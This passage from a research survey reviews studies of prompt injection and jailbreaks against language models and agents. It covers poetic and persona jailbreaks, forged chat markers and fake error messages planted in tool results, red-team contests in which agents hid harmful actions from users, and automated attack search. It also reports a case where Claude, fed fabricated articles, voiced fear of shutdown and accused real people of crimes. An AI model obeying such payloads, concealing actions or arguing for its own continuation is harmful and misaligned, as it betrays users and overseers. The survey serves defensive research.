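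The scoring is open to some criticism. The three judge models were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. The judges could label an answer unsafe for complying with a harmful request even if the answer contained no usable instructions. Human annotators checked 600 answers and mostly agreed with the judges, so scoring errors probably don't explain the whole effect.

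The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* that the researchers should release their data, including the poems they withheld. Without the poems, outsiders can't check whether the request in each poem matches the one in the prose version. In a comment below the post, a reader relays the critic David Gerard's charge that the paper is marketing. Seven of the paper's ten authors list an affiliation with DEXAI, a company that sells services related to ethical AI. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

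In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, tested which features of the poems mattered. They studied one model, Qwen3-14B, on which attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time in prose and 46.9% in verse. In 30 pairs of prose and verse prompts, they added or removed one poetic device at a time. Removing the rhyme scheme made 5 of 30 successful poems fail, and adding one made 7 of 30 refused prose requests succeed.

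In those seven cases, however, the researchers had replaced words that often trigger refusals with synonyms to make the lines rhyme, and the rhyme itself wasn't the cause. Moving the explicitly harmful words from the prose into the poems changed whether the model complied. No single poetic device was necessary or sufficient. Although the fixed-request design kept the aim of each request the same, converting it into verse changed its vocabulary as well as its style, and the poems were on average 3.3 times longer than the prose.

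*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) extends the approach to 40 prompts written as folktales and suggests that two mechanisms work together. Refusal training may not cover unusual forms of a request, and a literary task may give the model a goal that competes with its safety rules. The second mechanism would also fit the Bengali results, in which models wrote newspaper articles containing information they should have withheld.

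### Imitation chat markers in tool results

An attacker who writes a tool result can also imitate the system around the model, for example by forging the special markers that the harness puts between the parts of the prompt. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, planted forged markers in tool results so that the opening of the payload looked like a new system message and the attacker's instruction looked like a message from the user.

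This is close to a fixed-request experiment because the instruction is the same with or without the markers. Chang and colleagues also tested persuasion. For each instruction, they had GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant discuss why the action is necessary and the assistant agrees to do it. The attacker can plant the whole conversation in one tool result. The table gives average success rates for six open-weight models on InjecAgent and on three of AgentDojo's environments.

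| Benchmark and content | Plain text | With forged markers |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, instruction | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| InjecAgent, invented conversation | 7.7% | 52.3% |
| AgentDojo, instruction | 5.2% | 32.1% |
| AgentDojo, invented conversation | 20.0% | 39.0% |

The markers raised the average in all four comparisons. The invented conversation alone made the attack more effective on AgentDojo but less effective on InjecAgent, so persuasion was less reliable than forging the source.

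Results varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the instruction never worked against GLM-4.5 in plain text but succeeded 57.3% of the time with markers. Against Grok-2, the success rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues attribute the small increase to Grok-2's own format, which doesn't separate roles as clearly.

The markers usually had to resemble the target model's own for the attack to work. On InjecAgent, Llama 4 Maverick followed the plain instruction 50% of the time. It followed the instruction 79% of the time when it carried Llama's own markers, but only 14% of the time when it carried GLM-4.5's. Unusual formatting in general therefore doesn't explain the effect. Attackers can still succeed without knowing the target's format. Gemini 2.5 Pro's format isn't public, yet it followed the instruction 27.4% of the time on InjecAgent with markers copied from Qwen3,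 up from 1.4%. A version that combined the markers of several model families succeeded more often than plain text on all three models in that test.

A harness could defend against forged markers by removing anything in a tool result that looks like one. To test whether attackers could get around this, the researchers randomly altered 10% of the characters in the forged markers. The attacks still worked better than plain text, which suggests that a rough imitation of a marker is enough. This fits the theory of role confusion, which holds that models infer who is speaking partly from how the text looks.

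The forged markers often disrupted the user's own task. On AgentDojo, Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of user tasks under the plain attack but only 35.0% with the markers, so a user might be more likely to notice that something was wrong. Markers that deceive the agent can also make the payload easier for a filter to catch. When the researchers added injection detectors, the invented conversation got through more often in plain text than with markers.

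### Payloads disguised as notices and errors

Attackers can imitate the system's ordinary messages without copying its markers. Promptfoo's *Untrusted Content Agent Overrule*, a vulnerability catalogue entry, describes two such payloads from the paper *CausalArmor*. One looks like a notice that only a preview of the content is available and presents the attacker's task as the way to load the rest. The other imitates a failed tool call, including an error trace, and recommends the attacker's task as the fix.

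Both payloads make the task look necessary to fulfill the user's request, which is also persuasion because it gives a reason for the action. The false error depends heavily on register as well, since its technical details make it resemble a software message.

According to Promptfoo, the agent may accept the false requirement and repeat it in its own reasoning, which stays in the prompt. Removing the original payload may then not stop the attack, because the model can reconstruct the attacker's instruction from that reasoning. Promptfoo suggests deleting the reasoning too and having the agent plan again from the user's request. The entry gives no success rates and reports no independent reproduction. SIREN's results for forged error messages show that such payloads can work, but its tests didn't include the same instructions without the disguise, so the effect of the error format is unknown.

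### How far the chat results apply to tool results

The studies of user prompts suggest that presentation can change how a model responds to much the same request. The tests with forged markers and Ye and colleagues' experiment with one command in 212 templates suggest the same for tool results. However, the size of the effect in chat is weak evidence of its size in tool results.

One reason is that the attacks face different obstacles. In the studies of styles, Bengali and poetry, the user asks for something harmful and the attack succeeds if the model doesn't refuse. In most attacks through tool results, the request is an ordinary action, such as sending an email, and the agent has to mistake it for part of its job. A fearful tone or a poem might help prevent a refusal but do nothing to make a weather service's response look like an instruction from the user. The unusual style could even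 make the payload more conspicuous.

The poetry study and the forged-marker tests both included Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2 complied with 64.7% of the harmful poems and gpt-oss-120b with 8.9%. On AgentDojo, the order was reversed, and forged markers succeeded more often against gpt-oss-120b (51.4%) than against Kimi K2 (29.3%). On InjecAgent, the order was the same as for poetry, with success rates of 67.4% against Kimi K2 and 14.2% against gpt-oss-120b. A developer therefore couldn't rely on a model's resistance to harmful poems as evidence that it would resist forged markers.

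The chat results are more relevant when a payload contains a request the model would normally refuse, or when a filter at the tool boundary checks for particular words. Synonyms helped poems succeed, so rewording might also get a payload past such a filter. But the poetry study tested models without retrieval or agent software, and Panda and Rai, and Islam and colleagues, also put their requests directly to the models. A direct test would place the same requests, in the same styles, in both user messages and tool results. It would need to include both requests the model refuses and ordinary actions, since register may affect them differently.

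## Case studies and model measurements of self-effacement jailbreaks

Changing the style of a request can get past a refusal. A self-effacement jailbreak can instead target the character that refuses, with the request left unchanged.

Developers train a model to act as a particular character, a helpful assistant that declines certain requests. Self-effacement jailbreaks depend on the model refusing because it is acting as that character. If it is, text that gets it to drop the character may also stop the refusals. If training has instead made the model avoid certain content whatever character it plays, the same text should have little effect.

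### Removing an identity and installing another

In the earlier example, the library's assistant must not reveal which librarian works on Saturdays. An attacker might describe the model as a lookup table with no rules or opinions of its own, which removes the assistant identity and puts very little in its place. Or the attacker might describe it as a chatty colleague who enjoys telling people who is on shift, which gives the model a competing identity that tends to answer.

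If removing the model's usual character is enough to weaken its refusals, any text that moves the model away from that character should do so, whatever replaces it. If the new identity matters more, a model playing a kind character might refuse about as often as the assistant did. The distinction is a matter of degree, since even acting as a lookup table is a role of sorts, and many real jailbreaks both remove the usual character and supply a new one.

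### A close reading of one jailbreak

Ackles and Whitson examined one such jailbreak line by line. A hobbyist wrote it mainly for Claude and distributes it online. It casts the model as a woman who loves the user and whose identity consists of obeying him so that he never leaves. This gives the model a rival identity designed to have no independent judgement.

Their framework has sixteen categories of coercive control. Four need a body: physical violence, sexual violence, reproductive control and stalking. The other twelve, which they call "disembodied", can operate through text. In their notes on the jailbreak, they apply nine of these. "Identity imposition", for example, covers giving the model a personality and an invented past in which it has already complied with similar requests. "Threat" covers the warnings that a refusal would end the relationship, and "surveillance" covers reminders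 that the user can read the model's reasoning.

The category most relevant to agents is "reality control", in which the controller decides how the target interprets events. The jailbreak labels both safety reminders and the model's own doubts as hostile injections, and gives the model a set response to the reminders. Developers train models to distrust injected text, and the attacker uses that distrust against genuine safety messages. Nobody has shown that this training makes the jailbreak more effective, but it would be worth testing.

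Ackles and Whitson argue that the weakness comes from training on human ratings, which rewards a model for winning approval. A character who is terrified of disapproval takes this tendency to an extreme. If they are right, training a model to be more attentive to its user would not help. Their argument is plausible, but a model might instead comply because it is good at staying in character.

We can't tell from a close reading which of these explanations is right. The analysis covers a single document, uses the categories as heuristics and doesn't test the prompt, so it can't show which parts are necessary. The evidence that the jailbreak works is a Reddit post advertising it, which shows Claude Opus 4.6 producing malware and weapon-making instructions. The jailbreak's creator considers the romance essential, yet he switched to a forged policy for Opus 5.5, perhaps because the persona had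 stopped working or he had found something better.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured what happens inside a model when it leaves its usual character. They used the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, with five system prompts for each. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which made 1,200 answers per role.
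2. A judge model assessed how fully each answer took on the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
3. They averaged the model's internal activations over the remaining answers, which gave a vector (a list of numbers) for each role.
4. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self.
5. They subtracted the average role vector from the ordinary one.

The result is the Assistant Axis:

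$$v=\bar a_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar a_r$$

Here $\bar a_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activation for the ordinary assistant, and $\bar a_r$ is the average for role $r$, where $r$ ranges over the $R$ roles that the model fully adopted. For any activation $h$, the projection $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far the model is towards the assistant end.

One could compute a vector like this for any group of answers, so the vector alone might mean very little. Lu and colleagues also looked for the main direction in which the role vectors differ, without using the ordinary assistant at all. Roles like consultant and reviewer were at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. When they placed the ordinary assistant on this scale, it fell close to the consultant end. All three models had nearly the same arrangement of roles, which suggests that the axis reflects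 something real about how they represent characters.

To study jailbreaks, the researchers took 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question from an earlier collection. With the persona in the system prompt, the models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the questions. This is close to the test that self-effacement requires, because the models rarely gave harmful answers without the identity text. However, the personas were people who would want to answer, such as an extremist asked about sabotage, so the large rise doesn't show that removing the assistant identity is enough to produce harmful answers.

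Lu and colleagues then changed the activations directly. Pushing them towards the assistant end made harmful answers much less common. The model usually gave a harmless answer to the question instead of refusing. Pushing them the other way raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, perhaps because it was already high.

Another experiment comes closer to separating the effect of removing the assistant's character from that of installing a new one. The model first answered an innocent question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further its first answer had moved from the assistant end, the more often its second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. A linear relationship of that strength would account for about 15% to 27% of the variation, so most of it has other causes, including the role itself. An angel and a demon were about equally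 far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave any. Leaving the assistant's character therefore seems to make harmful answers possible, while the new character affects how likely they are.

The move away from the assistant may not last. In one conversation, a jailbreak cast Qwen as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's projection dropped sharply. It rose again as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and Qwen later refused half the time when asked about getting a fake passport. In other conversations, the most recent user message predicted the model's position well. Models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code but drifted away when users pressed them about their inner workings or feelings.

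An agent doing routine office work might therefore recover from a planted persona after a few ordinary steps, though it could do harm before then. These conversations contained no tool results, so it is unclear whether a web page would affect the model the way a user's message does.

### Limiting movement along the axis

The same measurement provides a possible defence. Activation capping sets a minimum value $\tau$ for the projection and corrects any activation that falls below it:

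$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big)$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 10. If the projection is 6, the minimum is −4, so the formula adds $4v$ and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The formula therefore doesn't alter the model's normal behavior as long as the projection stays close enough to the assistant end.

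Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ near the ordinary assistant's average and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The rate of harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. The models did no worse overall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

This is a good result for such a simple change, but a 60% cut to the original success rates of 65.3% to 88.5% would still let about 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. The researchers also chose the settings using the same kinds of jailbreak and the same benchmarks that they report, so the result may be slightly worse on new ones. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the cap, and their four benchmarks didn't include fiction or role-play, where the user may want the model to leave its usual character. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still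 took on the role but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused.

None of the three models was a frontier model or trained for step-by-step reasoning. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a model through an API would need the provider to apply it.

### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified one character it might move towards while they were studying a different problem. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers about a single subject, such as car maintenance, it began to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects.

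To find out why, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. One of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and decreasing it made the fine-tuned models less malicious, so the feature helps cause the behaviour in this setting.

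The feature also responded to persona jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and used the model o3-mini to pick out the jailbreaks that described a transgressive persona in detail. The feature's peak activation distinguished these from the ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from the other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the other group, so guessing would give 0.5.

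The second figure is more informative, because a persona jailbreak differs from an ordinary instruction in many ways, including length and vulgarity. Neither figure shows that the feature makes the jailbreaks succeed. To test this, the researchers would have to run the jailbreaks with the feature suppressed and see whether the model refused more often.

A passage that only denies the model's standing to judge would not count as a persona under o3-mini's instructions. The test therefore covers jailbreaks that give the model a rival identity but not those that mainly remove its own. It also doesn't show whether the feature would raise a false alarm when a user asks the model to play the villain in a story. A developer screening tool results this way would need to know that and the false-alarm rate at a particular threshold, which an AUROC doesn't provide.

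### Evolved persona prompts

The experiments on the Assistant Axis used personas that suited the harmful questions, whereas Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, looked for personas that would weaken refusals in general. They started with descriptions of 35 characters from novels and films and removed the names and backgrounds. In each round, a language model combined some of the descriptions and altered others, and the researchers kept the 35 with the lowest refusal rates. After 40 rounds, they put the best persona in the system prompt and tested it on new requests.

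The table shows results on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. The justification is an existing jailbreak method that rewrites each request to give it a respectable purpose.

| Added text | GPT-4o-mini, refusals | GPT-4o-mini, harmful answers | GPT-4o, refusals | GPT-4o, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 4.8% | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| Evolved persona | 1.3% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
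| Justification | 59.8% | 48.1% | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Both | 0.8% | 68.1% | 0.8% | 71.2% |

The persona almost eliminated refusals but barely increased harmful answers. The models typically made a joke and changed the subject without saying that they couldn't help, so counting only refusals would greatly overstate the attack's effect. The persona did make the justification 17 to 20 percentage points more effective. It helped other methods less reliably, and one of them became slightly less effective against GPT-4o on a second set of requests.

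According to the paper's abstract, refusals fell by 50% to 70% across several models. This range seems to refer to tests in which the researchers moved a persona to a model it had not evolved on, using the second collection. In those tests, refusals fell by 72 percentage points on GPT-4o, 55 on DeepSeek-V3 and 51 on Qwen2.5-14B, but only 19 on Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the evolution on GPT-4o-mini with a different goal, keeping the personas that produced the most harmful answers. The winning persona was cunning and hungry for power, whereas the earlier winner was playful. With the cunning persona, the model refused more often (23.7% against 3.4% on the second collection) but also gave more harmful answers (45.1% against 28.8%). This fits the comparison between the angel and the demon. Getting a model out of its usual character can remove the standard refusal, but whether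 it then does anything harmful depends a good deal on the persona it adopts.

Not all of the effect comes from identity, however. As the prompts for GPT-4o-mini evolved, the number with instructions to use short sentences rose from 1 of 35 to 29, and the number with instructions to use self-deprecating humour rose from 3 to 23. These instructions concern style, so the experiment mixes self-effacement with changes of register. The final prompt for GPT-4o also included an instruction to conceal that it was a language model, which is closer to removing an identity, but the researchers didn't test that instruction separately.

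The position of the persona matters for attacks through tool results. Zhang and colleagues tried each of the 35 original personas in three places and recorded the lowest refusal rate for each place. On GPT-4o-mini, it was 47.5% in the system prompt, 62.7% at the start of the user's message and 84.8% at the end. On GPT-4o, the original personas had little effect in any of the three places. A persona in a tool result might be even weaker, because tool results come after the user's message and developers train models to give them less authority, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

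### Evidence from tool results

The closest published case is *Tool-Mediated Belief Injection*, an undated report by AIM Intelligence, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. AIM ran conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 had a web search tool that returned fabricated articles. The user's messages were ordinary questions.

The user first asked for news about a company, and the tool returned articles that mentioned leaked documents. When the user asked for more, the tool returned allegations by whistleblowers and made-up statements attributed to other copies of Claude. The user then asked whether this was about Claude itself. Claude began to describe the allegations as familiar and to express worry that someone would shut it down and replace it. Over the next few turns, it accused real people of crimes.

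This suggests that text from a tool can change how a model describes itself. But AIM doesn't give the number of runs or the success rates, and the report cites no paper with fuller results. The articles weren't the only cause, because the change came after the user had connected them to the model. There was no comparison in which the user asked the same questions and the tool returned genuine news. The attacker also controlled everything the search tool returned, which is much more control than someone who can edit only one web page would have.

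It is also an odd example of self-effacement, because the model claimed fears and interests of its own, whereas the jailbreak that Ackles and Whitson analysed reduces the model to obedience. The model did set aside its usual self-description, and questions about a model's inner life were among those that caused drift in Lu and colleagues' conversations. A move along the Assistant Axis is therefore plausible, but AIM could not check for one because it had no access to Claude's activations.

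AIM did compare results with and without tools in a separate test. Without tools, Claude refused to engage with unverified allegations against a public figure. With fabricated testimony and court documents in its search results, it eventually drafted an article that presented the allegations as credible. However, this test didn't target the model's identity, and AIM describes nothing about it in the results. Claude may have believed the evidence, which would make this closer to the planted falsehoods in the retrieval experiments. The other test did change the model's self-description, but without first establishing a refusal.

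Other evidence is more indirect. It is unclear whether the persona templates that Rall and colleagues planted in a web page had any refusal to overcome. Hofer and colleagues used a model to write injections, and the strategies they suggested to it included an unrestricted persona and threats to shut the agent down. Researchers evidently consider the method worth trying, but that isn't evidence that it works. Ye and colleagues describe a run in which an agent, after reading forged reasoning on a web page, noted that uploading secrets was not allowed and then uploaded them. The forged reasoning replaced the agent's judgement without giving it a new identity.

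Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of identity text in tool results. Results from chat can't fill this gap, because in chat the user supplies both the persona and the harmful request. An attacker who writes a web page usually has to plant both. If the user happens to make the harmful request, the page only has to weaken the model's refusal, but the attacker has to wait for such a user. Saved memory could help the attacker by carrying the identity text into later sessions, where the user might make the request, as it carried injections in the experiments on agent memory.

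A controlled test would add either an identity passage or a neutral passage of the same length to requests that the model refuses, placing the passage in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool result. The harmful request would come from the user in half the runs and from the tool in the other half. The main measure would have to be harmful answers or actions, since Zhang and colleagues' results show that counting refusals can be misleading. With an open-weight model, the experimenter could also record the model's position on the Assistant Axis after each tool result, to see whether the passage had moved the model even when it still refused.

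## Red-team competitions and automated attack search

In red-team competitions, people attack a system to find its weaknesses and can rewrite a payload that fails. Search programs do the same automatically. Most benchmark tests use fixed payloads, so results from competitions and search programs are closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. Those results also depend on the attackers' skill and the number of tries they get.

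### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest to attack agents built on 13 models. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the contest over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

The contest had 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Each scenario began partway through a user's task, and the entrant filled one gap in the outside text. In one, the user asks whether any emails are urgent, and the entrant writes part of a marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. This action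 doesn't stand out because the agent is already handling email, but the user could miss the deadline.

In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7 on every criterion. The reply always had to hide both the injection and the action, and in some scenarios it also had to give the user a false explanation. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the judge.

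Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply. This requirement makes the published success rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those replies passed the judge, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a published rate of 0.5%, but only 24% of its harmful actions passed the judge, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is more relevant to a company worried about deleted files or stolen data.

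Other rules favoured the attacker. Entrants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked developers to switch off any extra filters. Real attackers usually know less, but they may get more than the single turn the contest allowed.

### Differences between models

Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% against Kimi K2, all between the rates for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, entrants successfully attacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

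The contest's ranking of models is more reliable than its percentages, because the contest hid the models' names and most models faced a similar number of attackers. The percentages depend on what entrants chose to attack, and the 50 most active entrants made about 88% of the attempts. The percentages also count every early experiment that someone abandoned. Anthropic proposed the contest and its models did best, which would be more worrying if entrants had known which model they were attacking.

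More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31 and not statistically significant. INFUSE found almost the same weak relationship with a different test of capability.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on the weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. It may also be that only very good payloads beat a robust model, and those work on most models. Either way, an attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses should develop the payload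 against the most robust model available.

### The 27 strategies

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attempts and group the labels, then settled on 27 strategies by hand. All the attacks aimed at prompt injection. The table sorts the strategies by what they add to that aim, using the three kinds of attack defined at the start. This grouping is not in the paper, and some strategies could go in more than one row.

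| Kind | Strategies | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, stated directly | Overriding the rules; supplying a ready-made tool call; scripting the reply; ordering silence about the action; setting a condition for the action; joining a harmful command to harmless ones | 3.0% to 3.9% |
| Self-effacement | Telling the agent to stop thinking critically; replacing its persona; calling the situation a simulation or game | 3.3% to 4.1% |
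| Register manipulation | Forging the agent's reasoning, a system prompt, role markers, earlier messages, tool outputs or errors; impersonating an authority; imitating legitimate content; encoding the text; changing language | 1.9% to 4.3% |
| None of the three | Rewards and threats; justifications; false consensus; urgency; false prerequisites; redefining words; emotional appeals; repetition | 1.6% to 4.0% |

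Seven of the eight strategies in the last row are forms of persuasion or deception. They give the agent a reason to act, or a false belief about what the action does, without changing the agent's identity or who appears to be speaking. The eighth is repeating the request many times.

The ranges overlap so much that the kind of attack is a weak predictor of success. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, but this is not far above the overall 3.2%. The organisers had switched reasoning off for most models, so forged reasoning might be less effective against models that reason before answering. An attempt used about four strategies on average, so none of these rates measures one strategy by itself.

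The contest provides many examples of self-effacement text in tool results. Entrants tried to replace the agent's persona in 13,783 attempts, of which 3.3% succeeded, and told it to stop thinking critically in 13,494, of which 4.1% succeeded. A controlled test is still missing, because nobody ran the same payloads without the identity text, and the agent might not have refused the plain request.

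One unusually versatile template had 63 nearly identical variants, which succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It described the conversation as a simulation and included an imitation control panel, so that the agent would treat the planted instructions as coming from whoever ran the simulation. This combines self-effacement with an official register. Another template, which worked in five scenarios, gave the model a false ethical setting that determined how it should interpret its rules.

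### An email assistant with known defences

The contest described above tested models without external filters. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes another contest, in which attackers also had to get past defences that the organisers had told them about. In it, 839 people made 461,640 attempts on a simulated email assistant. The attacker's email had to make the assistant send a message to a particular address. In the hardest level, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

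Entrants couldn't see the assistant's reply. They did learn which steps had succeeded, such as whether the software had retrieved their email or a detector had flagged it, and they could try again without penalty. The main phase shows how many attacks failed at each step:

- Entrants submitted about 371,000 emails, and the software retrieved 362,000 of them.
- The defences missed 180,000 of the retrieved emails.
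- Of those, 7,200 made the assistant call the email tool.
- About 3,000 called it with the right address and content, which is less than 1% of all submissions.

The emails that the defences caught triggered the email tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for those that got through. The wording that made the model act also tended to alert the detector. Some entrants succeeded with emails that read like ordinary office messages, such as a friendly note from a colleague who had supposedly asked for a confirmation earlier and was now in trouble with the boss.

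The defences differed a good deal. The table gives results for the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, except for the last column, which averages over all levels and counts only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker, which reads the model's activations | 44% | 159 |
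| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All defences together | 17% | not given |

Fewer than 1% of emails succeeded, but one team in six beat all the defences at once because teams made many attempts and learned from them. After the organisers strengthened the defences for a second phase, no submission beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini. They changed several defences together, so the results don't show which improvement mattered most. The second phase also left out the two levels in which the software had to search for the attacker's email.

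A longer context seemed to make GPT-4o-mini easier to attack. Teams had the least success on the level with only two emails, even though the software always included the attacker's email. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a limit of training models on whose instructions to prioritize.

They also replayed attacks on models that weren't in the contest. GPT-4o followed 58% of them, GPT-5 mini 47% and GPT-5 23%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, followed 32%, compared with less than 5% on older benchmarks. The replayed emails were probably ones that had already triggered the tool, since only about 11% of all submissions in the main phase did so, and an average email would therefore succeed less often. Still, the Meta SecAlign result shows that a model can score well on a fixed benchmark and remain vulnerable to attacks that people had time to improve.

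### How IterInject uses feedback

Contests are slow and expensive, so researchers have automated the trial and error. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with disguises drawn from the strategies in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. For each attack, it runs a loop:

1. The software combines a disguise with the attacker's request and places the result in the outside text.
2. The agent does the user's task while the software records its actions.
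3. A program labels the outcome as a success, a partial success, detected or ignored, and adds a short description of what happened.
4. A language model reads the payload, the label and the record of earlier tries, and writes a new version.
5. The loop repeats until the attack works, the tries run out or the results stop improving.

After trying several disguises, the software also creates a new one based on the failures so far. For each new target, it first tries the disguises that worked on earlier ones. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but must see the agent's actions, which would usually mean practising on a copy of the product.

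The table gives success rates on 510 AgentDojo cases. AgentVigil is an older search method that changes payloads without diagnosing in detail why they failed.

| Model | Fixed payloads | AgentVigil | IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% |

IterInject raised the success rate by about nine percentage points on average, and AgentVigil by nearly six. Much of IterInject's gain therefore comes from the search itself, and a smaller part from its better diagnosis, which didn't help on GLM-5.1.

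The difference was far larger on InjecAgent, where the fixed payloads succeeded at most 3.6% of the time and IterInject's succeeded 33% to 90%. Testing with only the fixed payloads would have made these models look nearly immune.

Chen and colleagues also separated the effect of feedback from that of a good starting disguise. For harmful actions on InjecAgent, the bare request never worked on Qwen3.5-27B. Feedback alone raised the success rate to 18%, a good disguise without feedback raised it to 24%, and the two together raised it to 67%. Feedback seems to be most useful when the payload already has a plausible form. Part of its effect must come from having more tries, but the test did not compare it with the same number of unguided rewrites.

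Optimised payloads also fully succeeded against five of nine targets in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. But the agent in that test ran on MiniMax-M2.1, so the result is evidence about the product's other protections, not about how Claude would have responded.

### Reusing lessons from earlier attacks

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, an attacking agent that keeps a library of what worked and what failed. It built the library by attacking four models on practice cases. Against a new target, it selects the most relevant lessons and makes up to ten attempts, adjusting after each failure.

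On 21 test scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, PIMiner succeeded within ten tries against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 76% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 62%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 5% (one case). The models ranked in the same order on 30 AgentDojo cases, where PIMiner again succeeded against Opus 4.5 only once. The Opus 4.5 results are imprecise because there were so few cases, and one success in 21 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 24%.

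The library also helped PAIR, an older search method. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52% when it used the library. Knowledge gained on one model can therefore make attacks on another easier, much as attacks on Opus 4.5 transferred in the human contest.

Wang and colleagues also compare PIMiner's 29% success rate on its first try against Sonnet 4.5 with the human entrants' 1.0%. The 29-fold difference doesn't measure how much better the program is than people, because the human rate includes every rough experiment, while PIMiner started with a finished library and had already practised on Sonnet 4.5, among other models.

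### Injection rates published by developers

Some developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. The table lists several of these results. "IPI" (indirect prompt injection) refers to benchmarks that Gray Swan built from its contests.

| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
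| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI benchmark, Anthropic's card | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark, Anthropic's card | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI benchmark, Anthropic's card | – | 20.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI benchmark, OpenAI's card | – | 27.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | IPI benchmark, OpenAI's card | – | 8.5% in 15 |

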